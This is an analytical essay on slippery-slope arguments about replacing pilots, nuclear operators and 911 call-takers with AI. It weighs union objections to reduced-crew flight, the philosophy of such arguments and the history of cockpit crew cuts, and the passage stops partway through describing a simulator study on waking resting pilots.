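# Slippery-slope arguments about gradual replacement of human operators by AI in safety-critical work

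## The argument and its premises

In a slippery-slope argument, someone opposes a first step because they think it will probably lead, through later steps, to an outcome that people should avoid. Pilots' unions argue this way about artificial intelligence in the cockpit, and some critics of AI in nuclear plants and emergency call centres share the worry. Several of them grant that AI can help with part of the job. They fear that this help will become a reason to employ fewer people, that the smaller crew will start to seem normal, and that the cuts will continue until the AI works alone.

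The argument concerns the jobs of operators, the people who run, control or are responsible for a service while it is running, such as pilots, reactor operators and emergency call-takers. Their work is safety-critical, meaning that an error or delay can kill or seriously injure someone.

### From two pilots to none

European rules require at least two pilots on large airliners. The manufacturers Airbus and Dassault asked the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, to consider removing one pilot in two phases, according to *Multiplying Engagement* (2026), an article by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main pilots' union in the United States and Canada. In the first phase, extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO), both pilots would handle take-off and landing, but one would sit alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rested elsewhere on the aircraft. In the second, single-pilot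 operations (SiPO), one pilot would handle the whole flight with occasional help from the ground. EASA places SiPO "at a later stage".

Neither phase removes the last pilot, but the unions think the industry is heading there. Jason Ambrosi, ALPA's president, said in FLYING's *Global Transport Workers Push Back Against Single-Pilot Operations* that manufacturers are designing airliners for one pilot in cruise "and eventually with zero pilots". Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?* reported that the unions see eMCO as the start of such a slippery slope. They can point to a remark Christian Scherer made as chief executive of Airbus's commercial aircraft business, that "one pilot or zero pilot is effectively the same thing", which AVweb's *ALPA President Blasts Airbus-Driven Single-Pilot Initiative* picked up from The Sunday Times. He reasoned that an aircraft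 with one pilot must be able to take over if that pilot falls ill. He was talking about feasibility and announced no plan.

ALPA campaigns with the European Cockpit Association, the international pilots' federation IFALPA and, more recently, the International Transport Workers' Federation. Airbus, by contrast, presents eMCO as a way for pilots to balance work and rest on long flights, in a statement that appeared in The Independent's *Plans for planes to be flown with one pilot in cockpit*. Alexander Feldman, a Boeing executive, told a business summit that the technology for single-pilot flight exists and that the remaining question is "where the regulators and the general public feel comfortable", Fortune (2022) reported. FLYING's *Single Pilot Ops ‘A Profit-Driven Scheme,’ Pilot Unions Say* reports that more than 40 countries asked ICAO, the UN's aviation body, to help make single-pilot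 operations a reality. An ICAO (2022) working paper by European states is more guarded and treats both concepts as matters for safety regulators to examine.

The argument is looser outside aviation. PG&E uses generative AI to find documents at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant it operates in California. Tamara Kneese of Data & Society, a technology policy nonprofit, acknowledged in an interview with The Markup (2025) that such a tool can be efficient, but she doubted that the plant would use it for only one task: "I don't really trust that it would stop there." In New Orleans, an AI agent answers some 911 calls about car crashes, which led people to ask whether bots on emergency lines would become what *911 gets an AI assist* (Poltorak, 2026) calls "the new normal".

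### Four premises and a conclusion

Few of these critics set their reasoning out in steps. Put in order, it needs four premises:

1. Employers and regulators will make a first cut in staffing on the strength of AI help.
2. Each cut makes the next one more likely.
3. Nothing dependable stops the sequence before the AI works alone.
4. An AI that works alone, or with too few people beside it, serves the public worse.

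The conclusion is that employers and regulators should refuse the first cut, or tie it to a limit.

The opening premise, that someone will make the first cut, is a forecast that has not yet come true for airliners. EASA concluded in 2025 that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate an "equivalent level of safety" for eMCO, the regulatory test that a new arrangement must be at least as safe as the one it replaces. In *RCO Update*, written for ALPA, Francis (2025) reports that Ambrosi recalled talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026 and said that the push "has stalled". New Orleans is harder to classify. Karl Fasold, who runs the city's 911 district, denies that AI is replacing dispatchers, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026). But a service can also shrink without anyone deciding that it should, if posts stay vacant for years while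 software takes over part of the work. If that counts as a first cut, the opening premise is much easier to satisfy.

One cut could make another more likely in three ways. The first is through engineering. Scherer's remark suggests that once a manufacturer has built an aircraft that can rescue passengers from an incapacitated pilot, it has already paid for most of what a pilotless aircraft needs. The second is through precedent. In *The Latest Threat to Air Safety?*, the pilots' union ALPA predicts that approval in Europe would put pressure on the American regulator to follow, in a "race to the bottom". The third is through a shifting baseline, where each step is judged against the previous step instead of the original situation. If eMCO became ordinary, regulators might compare a single-pilot flight with eMCO instead of with the two-pilot cockpit.

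The move from one step to the next can also be more innocent, because a period of safe eMCO flights would be evidence about the technology. Communications of the ACM describes SiPO as following only if the cruise automation has worked safely, which is how engineers are supposed to learn. The same sequence of events can be a slide or a well-run trial, depending on whether anyone would have gone back to the earlier step if the results had been bad.

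The claim that nothing dependable stops the sequence depends heavily on what counts as "dependable". Ron Hay, IFALPA's president, told ALPA's leaders that the push for smaller crews "will come back", and Francis describes EASA's new work on "smart cockpits" as a change of focus that leaves the underlying pressure in place. EASA does leave this possible, since it wants to develop the technology in two-pilot cockpits first and writes that the results may one day support new kinds of operation. Yet the unions' own record counts against the claim, because it shows that brakes exist. EASA applied its safety test and the concept failed it, and in the United States 190 members of the House and 35 senators signed letters in favour of two pilots. Hay would presumably answer that a brake is not dependable if it works only while unions keep lobbying, which seems a fair reply.

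The premise is also hard to reconcile with the milder form of the conclusion. If no limit can hold, tying the first cut to a limit achieves nothing, and the only option left is to refuse the cut. The two are consistent if the premise is only about the limits now in place, because a new and firmer limit might still hold.

The unions support the claim that the public would fare worse largely by citing flights that pilots rescued. In 2010 an engine exploded on a Qantas A380 with 469 people aboard, and the damage garbled the sensor readings. The automation then advised the crew, among other things, to move fuel from intact tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored such messages and landed safely. The case is powerful, but such cases do not show how often pilots rescue flights. *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations (eMCO)*, a 2021 position paper from the European Cockpit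 Association, itself concedes that there is "almost no data" on this.

### Inevitable, more likely, or harmful already

Critics move between versions of the slippery-slope argument that should be kept separate. The strong version claims that once any human operators are cut, the AI will inevitably end up working alone. A single case in which the cuts stopped permanently before that point is enough to refute it. The moderate version claims only that the first cut makes this outcome more likely, by enough to outweigh the cut's benefits. This version survives some counterexamples and is the one worth testing, but it requires an estimate of how much the likelihood rises, which the strong version does not. What makes such an estimate reasonable is a separate subject in philosophy and law.

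The remaining claim is that the first cut, eMCO, would be harmful even if no others followed. The unions make this claim in much of what they write. IFALPA expects reduced crews to cause "a serious reduction in flight safety". The European Cockpit Association argues that two pilots plus AI is safer than two pilots, while one pilot plus AI is more dangerous, and asks why manufacturers with safety-enhancing technology do not put it into two-pilot cockpits. It also warns that a pilot woken from deep rest may need up to 20 minutes to recover full mental capacity.

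The two lines of attack are slightly in tension. The more obvious the harm of a first cut, the more likely a regulator is to refuse it, which would prevent any slide. The slippery-slope argument is needed most where the first step looks almost harmless, as with a document search at a nuclear plant. Kneese's remark is a purer example of the argument than most of the pilots' case.

### What the operator still does

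Human oversight means people watching an AI system's work with the time, information, skill and authority to correct or stop it. A person assigned to this role may have none of these. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and lists training, alerting, override and recovery among the requirements for a workable role.

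There are several levels between an AI that helps a human operator and an AI that works alone. EASA has its own levels for aviation AI, and the match shown below is approximate.

| Arrangement | What the operator does | Nearest EASA level |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Decides and acts, with the AI's suggestions to hand | Level 1, assistance |
| A person approves each action | Accepts or rejects every proposal before it takes effect | Between Levels 1 and 2 |
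| A person watches and can intervene | Lets the AI act, and steps in when something looks wrong | Level 2, cooperation or collaboration |
| A person is on call | Does other work or rests until an alert comes | Level 3, advanced automation |
| Nobody is assigned | Nothing | Level 3 or beyond |

Most cockpit AI in public demonstrations is now on the lowest rung. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that one finalist in a competition at EASA's conference in September 2026 helps crews compare options, and that its maker, Kairós, insists that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". The rules that EASA proposed in November 2025 cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Its guidance extends to higher levels of automation. In June 2026 EASA (2026) published a draft on advanced automation, in which the person may be remote or "not present during the operation".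 An EASA slide about the levels shows fully autonomous AI with a question mark and a note that work on it depends on whether it is acceptable at all. The extension of guidance to operations without a person present is not enough to establish a slippery slope, as someone who fears one might conclude, because a regulator can write down what it would require of a system without ever approving one.

A ladder of this sort applies to individual tasks, so one service can be on several rungs at once. When a caller in New Orleans confirms to the AI agent that a crash has already been reported, the agent says that the crash is being dealt with, and no call-taker comes on the line. The service is close to the top rung for that call, while people still answer the others. The slide could therefore go up the ladder on one task or spread to new tasks on the same rung. Kneese worries about the spread to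 new tasks, and Fasold's promise that the agent will never handle real emergencies is a limit on it.

The argument also depends heavily on what kind of machine does the work. Engineers write the rules an autopilot follows, such as holding a set altitude, and can test it against each requirement. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system that developers train to continue text and that people use to converse, summarise, classify and act through software tools. Nobody writes its rules of conduct, which emerge from training data. EASA notes that the behaviour of systems that learn from data is hard to specify requirement by requirement, and that these systems may be sensitive to changes in context or to model updates. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, on European air traffic control, predicts that simple tasks will reach high automation without AI and that complex ones will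 need it.

This weakens the airline case as a guide to the others. *eMCO-SiPO Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) records that manufacturers based their interest in eMCO on automation already in the cockpit. That proposal relied little on language models, whereas a talking agent on an emergency line or a generative search tool in a nuclear plant immediately raises the issue of learned behaviour.

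### Three ways to have fewer people

A staffing step is a single reduction in the number of operators, the hours they spend on the task, or the share of AI output they check.

An employer can put fewer people on the task. eMCO does this for part of a flight, and ALPA adds that it would also let airlines drop the extra pilots they now carry on long routes. An employer can instead keep the same job title and give each person more cases. The European Cockpit Association foresees pilots at ground stations following several aircraft at once and needing precious time to grasp what is happening in any one of them. A third option is to have people check a smaller share of what the AI produces, which is the hardest cut to notice because the roster stays the same. It still matters to regulators. EASA suggests in its paper that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if people or other means fully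 and independently verify its outputs, but that it should have one if a safety-related activity relies on outputs without such a check. A company that moves from checking every output to checking samples has therefore changed the safety case, even if it dismisses no one.

### When the posts are already empty

The best reply to the slippery-slope argument is that many of these services cannot fill the posts they have. Fasold puts his 911 centre at about 40% short of full staffing, according to Government Technology, and Fox News describes shortages across the American 911 system. The New Orleans agent screens some duplicate crash calls when human call-takers are unavailable, as TechSpot explains. Without it, a call at such a moment may go unanswered, and a dozen drivers reporting the same collision can delay someone whose father has stopped breathing. Refusing the tool because of what might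 follow in ten years means accepting that harm now. Fasold estimates that it saves at least two hours of call-taker time a day, which is useful but equals only a quarter of one eight-hour shift, far too little to make up for the missing staff. He also attributes the shortfall partly to fiscal uncertainty, and city officials may feel less urgency about paying for more people if the phones become a little easier to manage.

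## When a slippery-slope argument is sound

The second premise is that each cut makes the next more likely, and less urgency about hiring is one small way this could happen. Most objections to slippery-slope arguments concern this link, and people who use the argument often invite these objections by naming only the first and last steps.

### Is it a fallacy?

Logic textbooks usually list the slippery slope among the fallacies. In *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a chapter of an online university textbook, Jarrette and Daly define it as an assertion that accepting one idea "will unavoidably lead to a series of negative outcomes", made without clear evidence of how. This definition rules out good slippery-slope arguments only because it includes the lack of evidence.

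Palomar College's *Slippery Slope* raises a more substantial objection. People do grow used to things that once seemed unacceptable, but they rarely move in only one direction, so the extreme is never inevitable. This counts against the strong version of the argument, but much less against the moderate one, since a service that cuts three posts and later restores one still has two fewer than it started with.

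*The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh, needs only the moderate version. Volokh says that a slope exists whenever a decision you might like makes it materially more likely that other people will later make one you oppose. Because different people will make the later decision, he rejects the common reply that if we can stop now, we can also stop later. EASA's present officials may be certain that they can tell eMCO from single-pilot flight, but their successors will make the later decision, and so will regulators in countries that never debated the earlier one. A clear line will therefore hold only if those later officials want it in the same place. Rizzo and Whitman's *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) sets a similar standard, that one step must make the next more likely, though not necessarily very likely.

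Other critics accept that some slippery-slope arguments are good but still distrust the habit of using them. Hugh LaFollette, in *Living on a Slippery Slope*, would avoid them in political debate because people mostly use them to defend the status quo by making others afraid of change. That is a serious worry for emergency lines, where the status quo includes unanswered calls. In *Once You Start Using Slippery Slope Arguments*, David Enoch makes a slippery-slope argument against using them at all. He writes that such arguments exploit people's imperfect ability to draw distinctions and keep to them, but that people must then also be imperfect at telling good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, and so ought not to use any. Like any other slippery-slope argument, his needs support, in this case some reason to think that people who accept a well-supported one really do go on to accept weak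 ones.

In a book-length study, the philosopher Douglas Walton (1992) argues that a good slippery-slope argument only shifts the burden of proof, so that people who want the change have to explain why it would stop where they say. Van der Burg (1993), in *Slippery Slope Arguments by Douglas Walton*, found this general thesis less interesting than the book's detailed analyses of cases. That seems right, because a general account of slippery-slope arguments can't settle whether a particular argument about replacing pilots or call-takers is sound.

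### Where control is lost

Walton (2015), in *The Basic Slippery Slope Argument*, sets stricter conditions than Volokh. Every slippery-slope argument is an argument from bad consequences, like a warning about side effects on a medicine bottle, but Walton also requires a loss of control. At the start of the sequence, the person deciding can stop at will. Somewhere in a grey zone further along, she loses that ability, without knowing in advance where. After that she can't avoid the disaster at the end. Walton calls whatever pushes her along a "driver".

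Walton's model case is a father who warns his daughter not to try heroin. A user takes the drug at first for pleasure and later to avoid the pain of withdrawal. Some people become addicted quickly and others slowly, so nobody can tell her after which dose she would be unable to stop. He adds in a footnote that even this sequence is not inevitable, since medical help may interrupt it.

Staffing has a plausible grey zone, the period when a service still has enough practised people to return to the old arrangement. An airline that had spent six months letting one pilot rest during the cruise could put both back at the controls the next day. After fifteen years of hiring fewer co-pilots, it would have too few to do so, and no one could say in which year that became true.

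The heroin case also fits less well because the addict is one person, whereas manufacturers, airlines and regulators divide the staffing decisions. Each may keep full control of its own decision while the overall sequence continues. Volokh's definition handles this more easily. Hinton (2020), in *Slippery Slopes Revisited*, objects that Walton's conditions fail to separate slippery slopes from other arguments about consequences. Philosophers have reason to care about that distinction, but a regulator can ask whether the evidence supports each link without settling it.

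Slippery-slope arguments often leave out the steps between the first change and the feared outcome. In 2015 Britain allowed the creation of babies with genetic material from three people, and opponents called this the first step to designer babies. The Economist replied that approving one procedure does not mean automatically approving others. Walton thinks the reply succeeds until the opponents fill in the missing steps. Kneese's remark about the document search at Diablo Canyon also leaves out the steps. She may well be right, but to turn the remark into an argument, she would have to name the task that comes after document search and explain why success with documents would make that task easier to approve. Her opponents could then try replying that someone can draw a clear line in the grey zone, such as a legal minimum crew. Walton considers this one of the most important standard replies.

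### Causes, precedents and heaps

Walton distinguishes a causal form, a precedent form and a form that rests on vague terms, along with a mixture of all of them.

In the causal form of the argument, each step creates the conditions for the next. Suppose an emergency centre lets an AI agent take some calls about crashes. The queue shortens, so the city leaves vacancies unfilled. The remaining call-takers now get mostly harrowing calls, more of them resign, and the centre gives the agent another category of call to cover the gap. This can happen without anyone changing their mind about whether AI should answer emergency calls. The example is hypothetical, but a researcher could check each step against records.

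Precedent can create a slippery slope because of the duty to treat like cases alike. Walton's example is the US Supreme Court's 1989 decision on flag burning. Justice Brennan asked whether a government that could protect the national flag could also protect state flags, the presidential seal and copies of the Constitution, and saw no defensible place to stop. If EASA approved eMCO for one aircraft with certain safeguards, a second manufacturer with the same safeguards would have a strong claim to approval as well. That would extend eMCO to more aircraft but would not lead to flights with only one pilot on board, because the reasons for approval would presumably include a second pilot resting within reach.

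People do forget the reasons for a decision, however. Volokh describes a Supreme Court ruling that let police record the numbers a person dials without a warrant. The Court gave several grounds, including that callers know the telephone company keeps such records. More than twenty years later, people cited the ruling in a debate about tracking internet use without mentioning this ground, which didn't apply to the internet. An airline could one day cite an eMCO approval as proof that one pilot can manage a cruise, without mentioning that a second pilot was resting on board.

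The vagueness form goes back to the paradox of the heap, which ancient writers attributed to Eubulides. A heap of sand is still a heap after losing one grain, but repeating this step often enough seems to force us to call a single grain a heap. Similarly, if an emergency centre copes with forty call-takers on a shift, it will surely cope with thirty-nine, and if with thirty-nine, then with thirty-eight. Each claim that one fewer makes no noticeable difference may be true, but the same claim about all the removals together is false because differences too small to notice still add up. Walton does not count the paradox itself as a slippery-slope argument, because it does not warn against a first step, but it explains where the grey zone comes from.

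The paradox of the heap fits some staffing changes better than others. An employer can lower the share of AI output that people check from 100% to 99% to 98%, almost like removing grains from a heap one at a time. But nobody could remove one of two pilots without noticing. The only vague quantity in the pilots' case is the number of hours one pilot may spend alone, since an airline with permission for four hours could ask for four and a half.

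### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an employer has made the first cut and would have to take five more steps before an AI worked alone. If each step has an 80% chance of following the one before, the chance of reaching the end is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 95% per step, it is about 77%. The end can therefore be unlikely even if every step looks likely, and two people whose estimates for each step differ by only fifteen percentage points will disagree widely about the outcome.

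The figures have to be conditional probabilities, meaning the chance of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. Writing S0 for the first cut and S1 to S5 for the later steps, the calculation is:

P(S1 to S5, given S0) = P(S1 given S0) × P(S2 given S0 and S1) × … × P(S5 given S0 to S4)

Suppose the first of two steps has a 50% chance of happening, and the second can happen only after the first, and then has an 80% chance. The overall chance of the second step is 40%, which is also the chance that both happen. Multiplying 50% by 40% would give 20% for the pair, half the true figure, because it counts the doubt about the first step twice.

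When a mechanism links the steps, taking the earlier ones makes the later ones more likely. Without such a mechanism, five steps that each have a 60% chance of happening have about an 8% chance of all happening. If each step makes the next easier, so that the chances are 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the chance of all five happening is about 29%. The critic's case depends on this increase, which a list of plausible-sounding steps doesn't establish.

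The probability of further cuts can also rise because the first cut reveals that the airline was determined to cut all along. Observers should then expect more cuts, even though the first did nothing to cause them. Volokh defends being wary of even modest proposals from people who openly want the larger change, a rule of thumb that fits this case. Scherer's remark about one pilot and zero pilots would make a union wary for this reason. But the remark would be evidence of what Airbus might want, and refusing the first cut would not remove that wish.

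The first staff cut adds to the danger only to the extent that it makes the AI more likely to end up working alone. If that chance is 33% with the cut and 10% without it, perhaps because a manufacturer goes straight to a pilotless design, the cut adds 23 percentage points. Refusing it then makes sense if the harm of the end state is more than about four times the benefit of the cut. The critic's case is stronger than this calculation suggests, because the harm may come before the last step. At 80% per step, there is a 51% chance of going at least three steps, and three may already leave too few people. All these numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones for cockpits or call centres.

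### A baseline that moves

A shifting baseline can allow a great deal of harm even if every decision-maker follows the rules. Suppose a regulator accepts any step that raises the risk of a fatal accident by no more than 5% over the level just before it. If the risk starts at 100 and each step uses the full allowance, it rises to 105 after the first step, 110.25 after the second, and about 163 after the tenth, a total increase of 63%. If the regulator instead measured every step against the original level, the limit would stay at 105, and it would have to reject any further increase after the first step.

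Requiring an equivalent level of safety is a stricter test because it allows no increase in risk. If regulators applied it perfectly, it would stop the compounding even if the baseline moved. But nobody can measure the risk of rare accidents perfectly, so a regulator will sometimes unknowingly accept a small increase, and with a moving baseline those errors can accumulate.

Fixing the baseline at the original situation also has a weakness. Suppose a new AI tool would cut risk by 20% with both pilots at the controls, and removing one pilot would then raise it by 20%. Together, the changes multiply the original risk by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so one pilot with the tool is slightly safer than the old two-pilot cockpit but 20% more dangerous than two pilots with the tool. The European Cockpit Association is in effect demanding this second comparison when it asks why manufacturers don't put their safety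 technology into two-pilot cockpits. The baseline therefore has to be the full original crew with the new equipment.

### Money already spent

Volokh uses an imaginary vote on street cameras to show how one step can lead to another through cost alone. Sixty per cent of voters like the idea of cameras with face recognition and permanent archives, 20% want only plain cameras, and 20% want none. But 30% of the people in each of the first two groups think cameras cost too much. A direct vote on full surveillance therefore gets 42% and fails, while plain cameras get 56% and narrowly pass if a change needs 55%. A few years later the cameras are already up, so the cost objection is gone and full surveillance wins with 60%, which means the voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about the result they most opposed.

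The slide depends on the 18% of voters who would rather not pay for cameras but want full use of any the town has bought. If all the voters at each extreme preferred plain cameras to the other extreme, the moderates could vote with one side to install cameras and with the other to prevent their full use.

An airline could easily resemble that 18%. eMCO is an expensive middle position, since the airline pays for the equipment that lets one pilot fly alone and keeps paying two pilots. A manager who preferred the ordinary cockpit might still want to switch to a single pilot once the equipment was in place. Middle positions can also be awkward to run. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes* points out that a nuanced rule takes effort to apply and leaves room for error. In New Orleans, the promise that the agent will never handle real emergencies requires a person or program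 to keep deciding which calls are real emergencies.

If money already spent on eMCO makes single-pilot flight more likely, its estimated cost should fall after airlines have bought eMCO aircraft, and the manufacturers' business case for eMCO might already include savings from single-pilot flight. This mechanism would be less plausible if the expensive parts of single-pilot flight, such as a network of ground stations, had little in common with eMCO, or if airlines operated eMCO for many years and showed no interest in going further.

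### Years without an accident

People often assume that something is all right because it is allowed. Volokh thinks this can be a sensible shortcut for someone who has no time to study the question and trusts the officials who did. He conjectures that it has more effect when the subject is complicated and few people have strong views on it. If so, this kind of slide is more likely with a search tool in a nuclear plant than with automation in the cockpit, since most passengers already have an opinion about pilots.

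People's attitude to an option can also depend on what they compare it with. In an experiment that Volokh describes, half the participants who saw a basic and a mid-range camera judged the mid-range one the better deal. Another group also saw a high-end model, and they favoured the mid-range camera over the basic one by more than two and a half to one. Single-pilot flight looks extreme next to flight with two pilots, but with eMCO in service it would be the middle option between eMCO and an empty cockpit.

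Operating without accidents is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence when accidents are rare. After a million flights without an accident, a statistician can rule out, with 95% confidence, only accident rates above about three per million. Fatal accidents on large airliners are already rarer than that. Flying with a reduced crew could therefore be considerably more dangerous than flying with two pilots and still go on for years without an accident.

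In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how such a record affects an organisation. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to damage them. Engineers found damage after some early flights, analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, so the flights continued. As more flights with damaged rings ended safely, the engineers came to expect the damage. In January 1986 a seal failed after a cold night, and all seven astronauts aboard Challenger died. Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of such damage the normalisation of deviance. On her account, the people involved were mostly following their organisation's procedures and did not think they were taking reckless risks.

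Vaughan's account does not apply to an authorised staffing change alone, because such a change is not deviance. Suppose a resting pilot must be able to return to the controls within a set time, but pilots sometimes take longer and nothing bad happens. Her account applies if the airline then treats the longer time as normal or the regulator rewrites the limit to match. Her case is limited evidence of how common this pattern is, because she chose it after the disaster, and books are rarely written about organisations that noticed a warning and went back to the old limit.

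The slippery-slope mechanism is probably at work if officials approve the next step and cite only a record without incidents. It is not at work if they wrote down beforehand which results would make them reverse the first step, and reversed it when those results came in. Volokh advises opponents to bargain for a sound evaluation while the first step is still under debate, when they have the most influence.

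### Changes too small to notice

A small change may pass because few people think it is worth arguing about. Volokh writes that voters and legislators have limited time and tend to leave minor matters to experts or to whoever cares most. Reporters would rather cover a new development than the sixth or seventh step in an old one. Someone who objects anyway risks looking petty or extreme.

To have even odds of detecting a 5% rise in accidents from accident counts alone, investigators would need roughly 3,000 accidents under the old arrangement and slightly more under the new one, over the same amount of flying. Ten such steps produce a 63% rise, which investigators would have the same odds of detecting after about 25 accidents under the old arrangement and 41 under the new. Safety researchers improve on these odds by using simulators and near misses. Still, people who examine the steps one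 at a time may never detect a rise that they would find by comparing the first arrangement with the last.

If a regulator rejected a large reduction and later accepted the same reduction in parts, that would be a clear sign of this mechanism. Shorter reviews for later steps would also be evidence of it, unless the earlier reviews had already settled the hard questions. Growing scrutiny would be evidence against it. The airline case looks unusual in this respect, because pilots' unions have brought members of Congress into the argument before any large airliner has flown passengers with a reduced crew. A change in the share of AI summaries that staff check at an emergency centre is unlikely to attract so much attention.

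### No way back

Some effects of a staffing cut don't lead to the next cut but make the last one harder to undo. Pilots lose manual skill without practice. Future captains also gain much of their experience in the second seat, so an airline that removed it would have fewer of the pilots it needed to restore it. These effects come closest to Walton's loss of control, because a service may not discover that it can't reverse a cut until it tries.

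Staff cuts can also weaken the people who resist further cuts. Volokh gives the example of a handgun ban. Half the public own guns and oppose the ban by 80% to 20%, while the other half support it by 75% to 25%, so 52.5% are against. If a lesser restriction gradually reduces ownership to 40% of the public, opposition falls to 47% and the ban can pass, although neither group has changed its views. Pilots' unions are among the main obstacles to smaller crews, and fewer pilots would mean fewer members and less money for lobbying. Cuts could also strengthen the unions for a time, since a strike by a small group whom nobody can replace is hard to withstand.

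Services that tried to reverse a staffing cut would provide evidence of how hard reversal is. If they needed years to retrain people, or gave up, cuts are as hard to reverse as the argument requires. If a service restored its old staffing within a few months, that would be strong evidence against the argument, at least for cuts of that size and age. An employer could also deliberately keep cuts reversible by maintaining a trained reserve and regular manual practice, although this would use up part of the savings.

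### The competitor's price

If one airline saves money with a smaller crew and lowers its fares, its rivals have to find the same saving somewhere or accept lower profits. A second airline may then cut its crews even if its managers thought the first was wrong to. ALPA's "race to the bottom" is the same process among regulators. A city budget can have a similar effect on an emergency centre, which has no rivals, if this year's reduced spending becomes the starting point for next year's.

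Jens Rasmussen, a Danish researcher on industrial safety, described such pressures in general terms in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation working within three boundaries. Beyond the first it goes bankrupt, beyond the second its staff have more work than they can bear, and beyond the third it has accidents. Managers try to stay away from bankruptcy and workers from overload, so both tend to move towards the accident boundary, which is harder to see than the others. This can happen without anyone deciding to accept more danger. Backup safeguards can hide the movement, because a system with several of them can lose one and still work normally. On most flights, the second pilot is a safeguard of this kind.

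According to Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, Rasmussen also held that people at work never follow rules to the letter. The conditions attached to a staffing approval may therefore be a poor guide to what crews are doing five years later.

*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* turns Rasmussen's account into a computer simulation, which reproduces the drift he described. The simulation shows that the forces he named are enough to produce drift, but not how strong they are in a real airline or control room. His account is also very easy to apply after an accident, when any earlier saving looks like a step towards the edge of safe operation.

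A fair test of Rasmussen's account would have to start before anything went wrong. Researchers could track spare capacity over several years, for instance by measuring how many calls wait in a queue, how often one person covers two jobs, and how long a resting pilot takes to return to duty. If spare capacity kept shrinking under financial pressure while the accident record stayed clean, that would be good evidence for the account. If the first airline to cut crews also passed its savings on in lower fares, and rivals cited those fares when they asked for smaller crews, the pressure would probably come from competition. An employer that restored staff after a near miss, even as its budget kept falling, would be a counterexample.

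## How far staffing has fallen in cockpits, trains and driverless cars

Airline cockpits provide the longest record of whether one staffing cut leads to another. The minimum crew on a long flight fell from five people to two in the forty or so years before 1981, and it has not fallen in the forty-five years since. Both sides of the slippery-slope debate can find support in this record, so it helps to look at why the cuts stopped when they did.

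### Five people, then two

In the 1940s an airliner crossing an ocean typically carried two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. The radio operator exchanged Morse code with the ground, and airlines dropped the job after the war as better voice radio let pilots talk to controllers themselves. Navigators worked out the aircraft's position from the stars and from radio signals. During the 1960s and early 1970s airlines replaced them with Doppler radar and then with inertial navigation, which calculates position from the aircraft's movements.

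Flight engineers, who managed the engines, fuel and electrical systems from a separate panel, lasted longer. From 1948 American rules required one on every airliner above 80,000 pounds. In the mid-1960s the regulator replaced this weight limit with a test of workload, then approved the DC-9 and the Boeing 737 for two pilots. ALPA resisted, and United, among others, flew its 737s with a third crew member for more than a decade. When manufacturers planned larger aircraft for two pilots, ALPA threatened a national stoppage. President Reagan appointed a task force, which concluded in July 1981 that safety did not justify a third person. ALPA accepted the finding, and Boeing's 767 entered service with two pilots in 1982, as did a new version of the 747 in 1989. Computers that monitored the aircraft's systems and alerted the pilots to faults had taken over most of the engineer's work.

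The harm that ALPA feared is hard to find in the accident statistics. Airbus's yearly *Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* sorts jets by generation, and the later generations, designed for two pilots, have much lower fatal accident rates than the earlier ones. The flight engineer may still have been useful, because the later jets also had better engines, map displays and, eventually, alarms that warn of high ground, which could explain the lower rates. Individual accidents provide evidence for both sides. In 1972, three crew members on an Eastern Air Lines flight were preoccupied with a faulty indicator light while their aircraft descended into the Everglades, and 101 people died. In 1989, a United DC-10 lost all its hydraulics, and an engineer and an off-duty instructor helped the two pilots steer it with engine power alone. Of the 296 people aboard, 184 survived.

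ALPA now defends as the minimum a crew size that it once considered too small. The safety record has improved even compared with the original situation, so this looks more like a mistake by the union in 1981 than a shifting baseline. That is a reason to ask for evidence when the union makes a similar prediction about eMCO, but little reason to assume that it is wrong again.

The earlier cuts also give only weak support to the premise that each cut makes the next more likely. Each depended on a separate invention, and removing the navigator did little to make the engineer's panel easier to automate. The radio operator, the navigator and the engineer each had a job that a machine could take over, but the second pilot largely shares the first pilot's job, catches mistakes and takes control if the first is incapacitated. To remove the second pilot, a manufacturer has to replace that checking,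 which is much harder. Union resistance can't be the only reason crews have stayed at two pilots, since unions also resisted the cut to two in 1981 and lost.

### Alone for two and a half hours

EASA commissioned the Dutch and German aerospace centres, NLR and DLR, to study whether eMCO could be as safe as flying with two pilots throughout, and they finished in June 2025. Pilots on two-pilot flights may already nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes at a time, a practice called controlled rest. Under eMCO, one pilot would be alone for 120 to 150 minutes, Rutten, Zon and Roelen write in the project's final report. Supporters can therefore describe eMCO as a longer version of an ordinary practice.

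Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025), in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6*, tested the effect of waking a resting pilot early. They planned for ten crews to fly one normal rest period and one interrupted one each, but recruited only five crews in ten months, possibly because they offered no pay and the subject had become politically sensitive. Each crew therefore flew only one version. The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep and took over an A320 simulator in mid-cruise at six. Two crews had the full rest period. For the other three, air traffic control announced after 67 minutes that the destination airport had closed, which meant waking the resting pilot, and three minutes later an engine caught fire.

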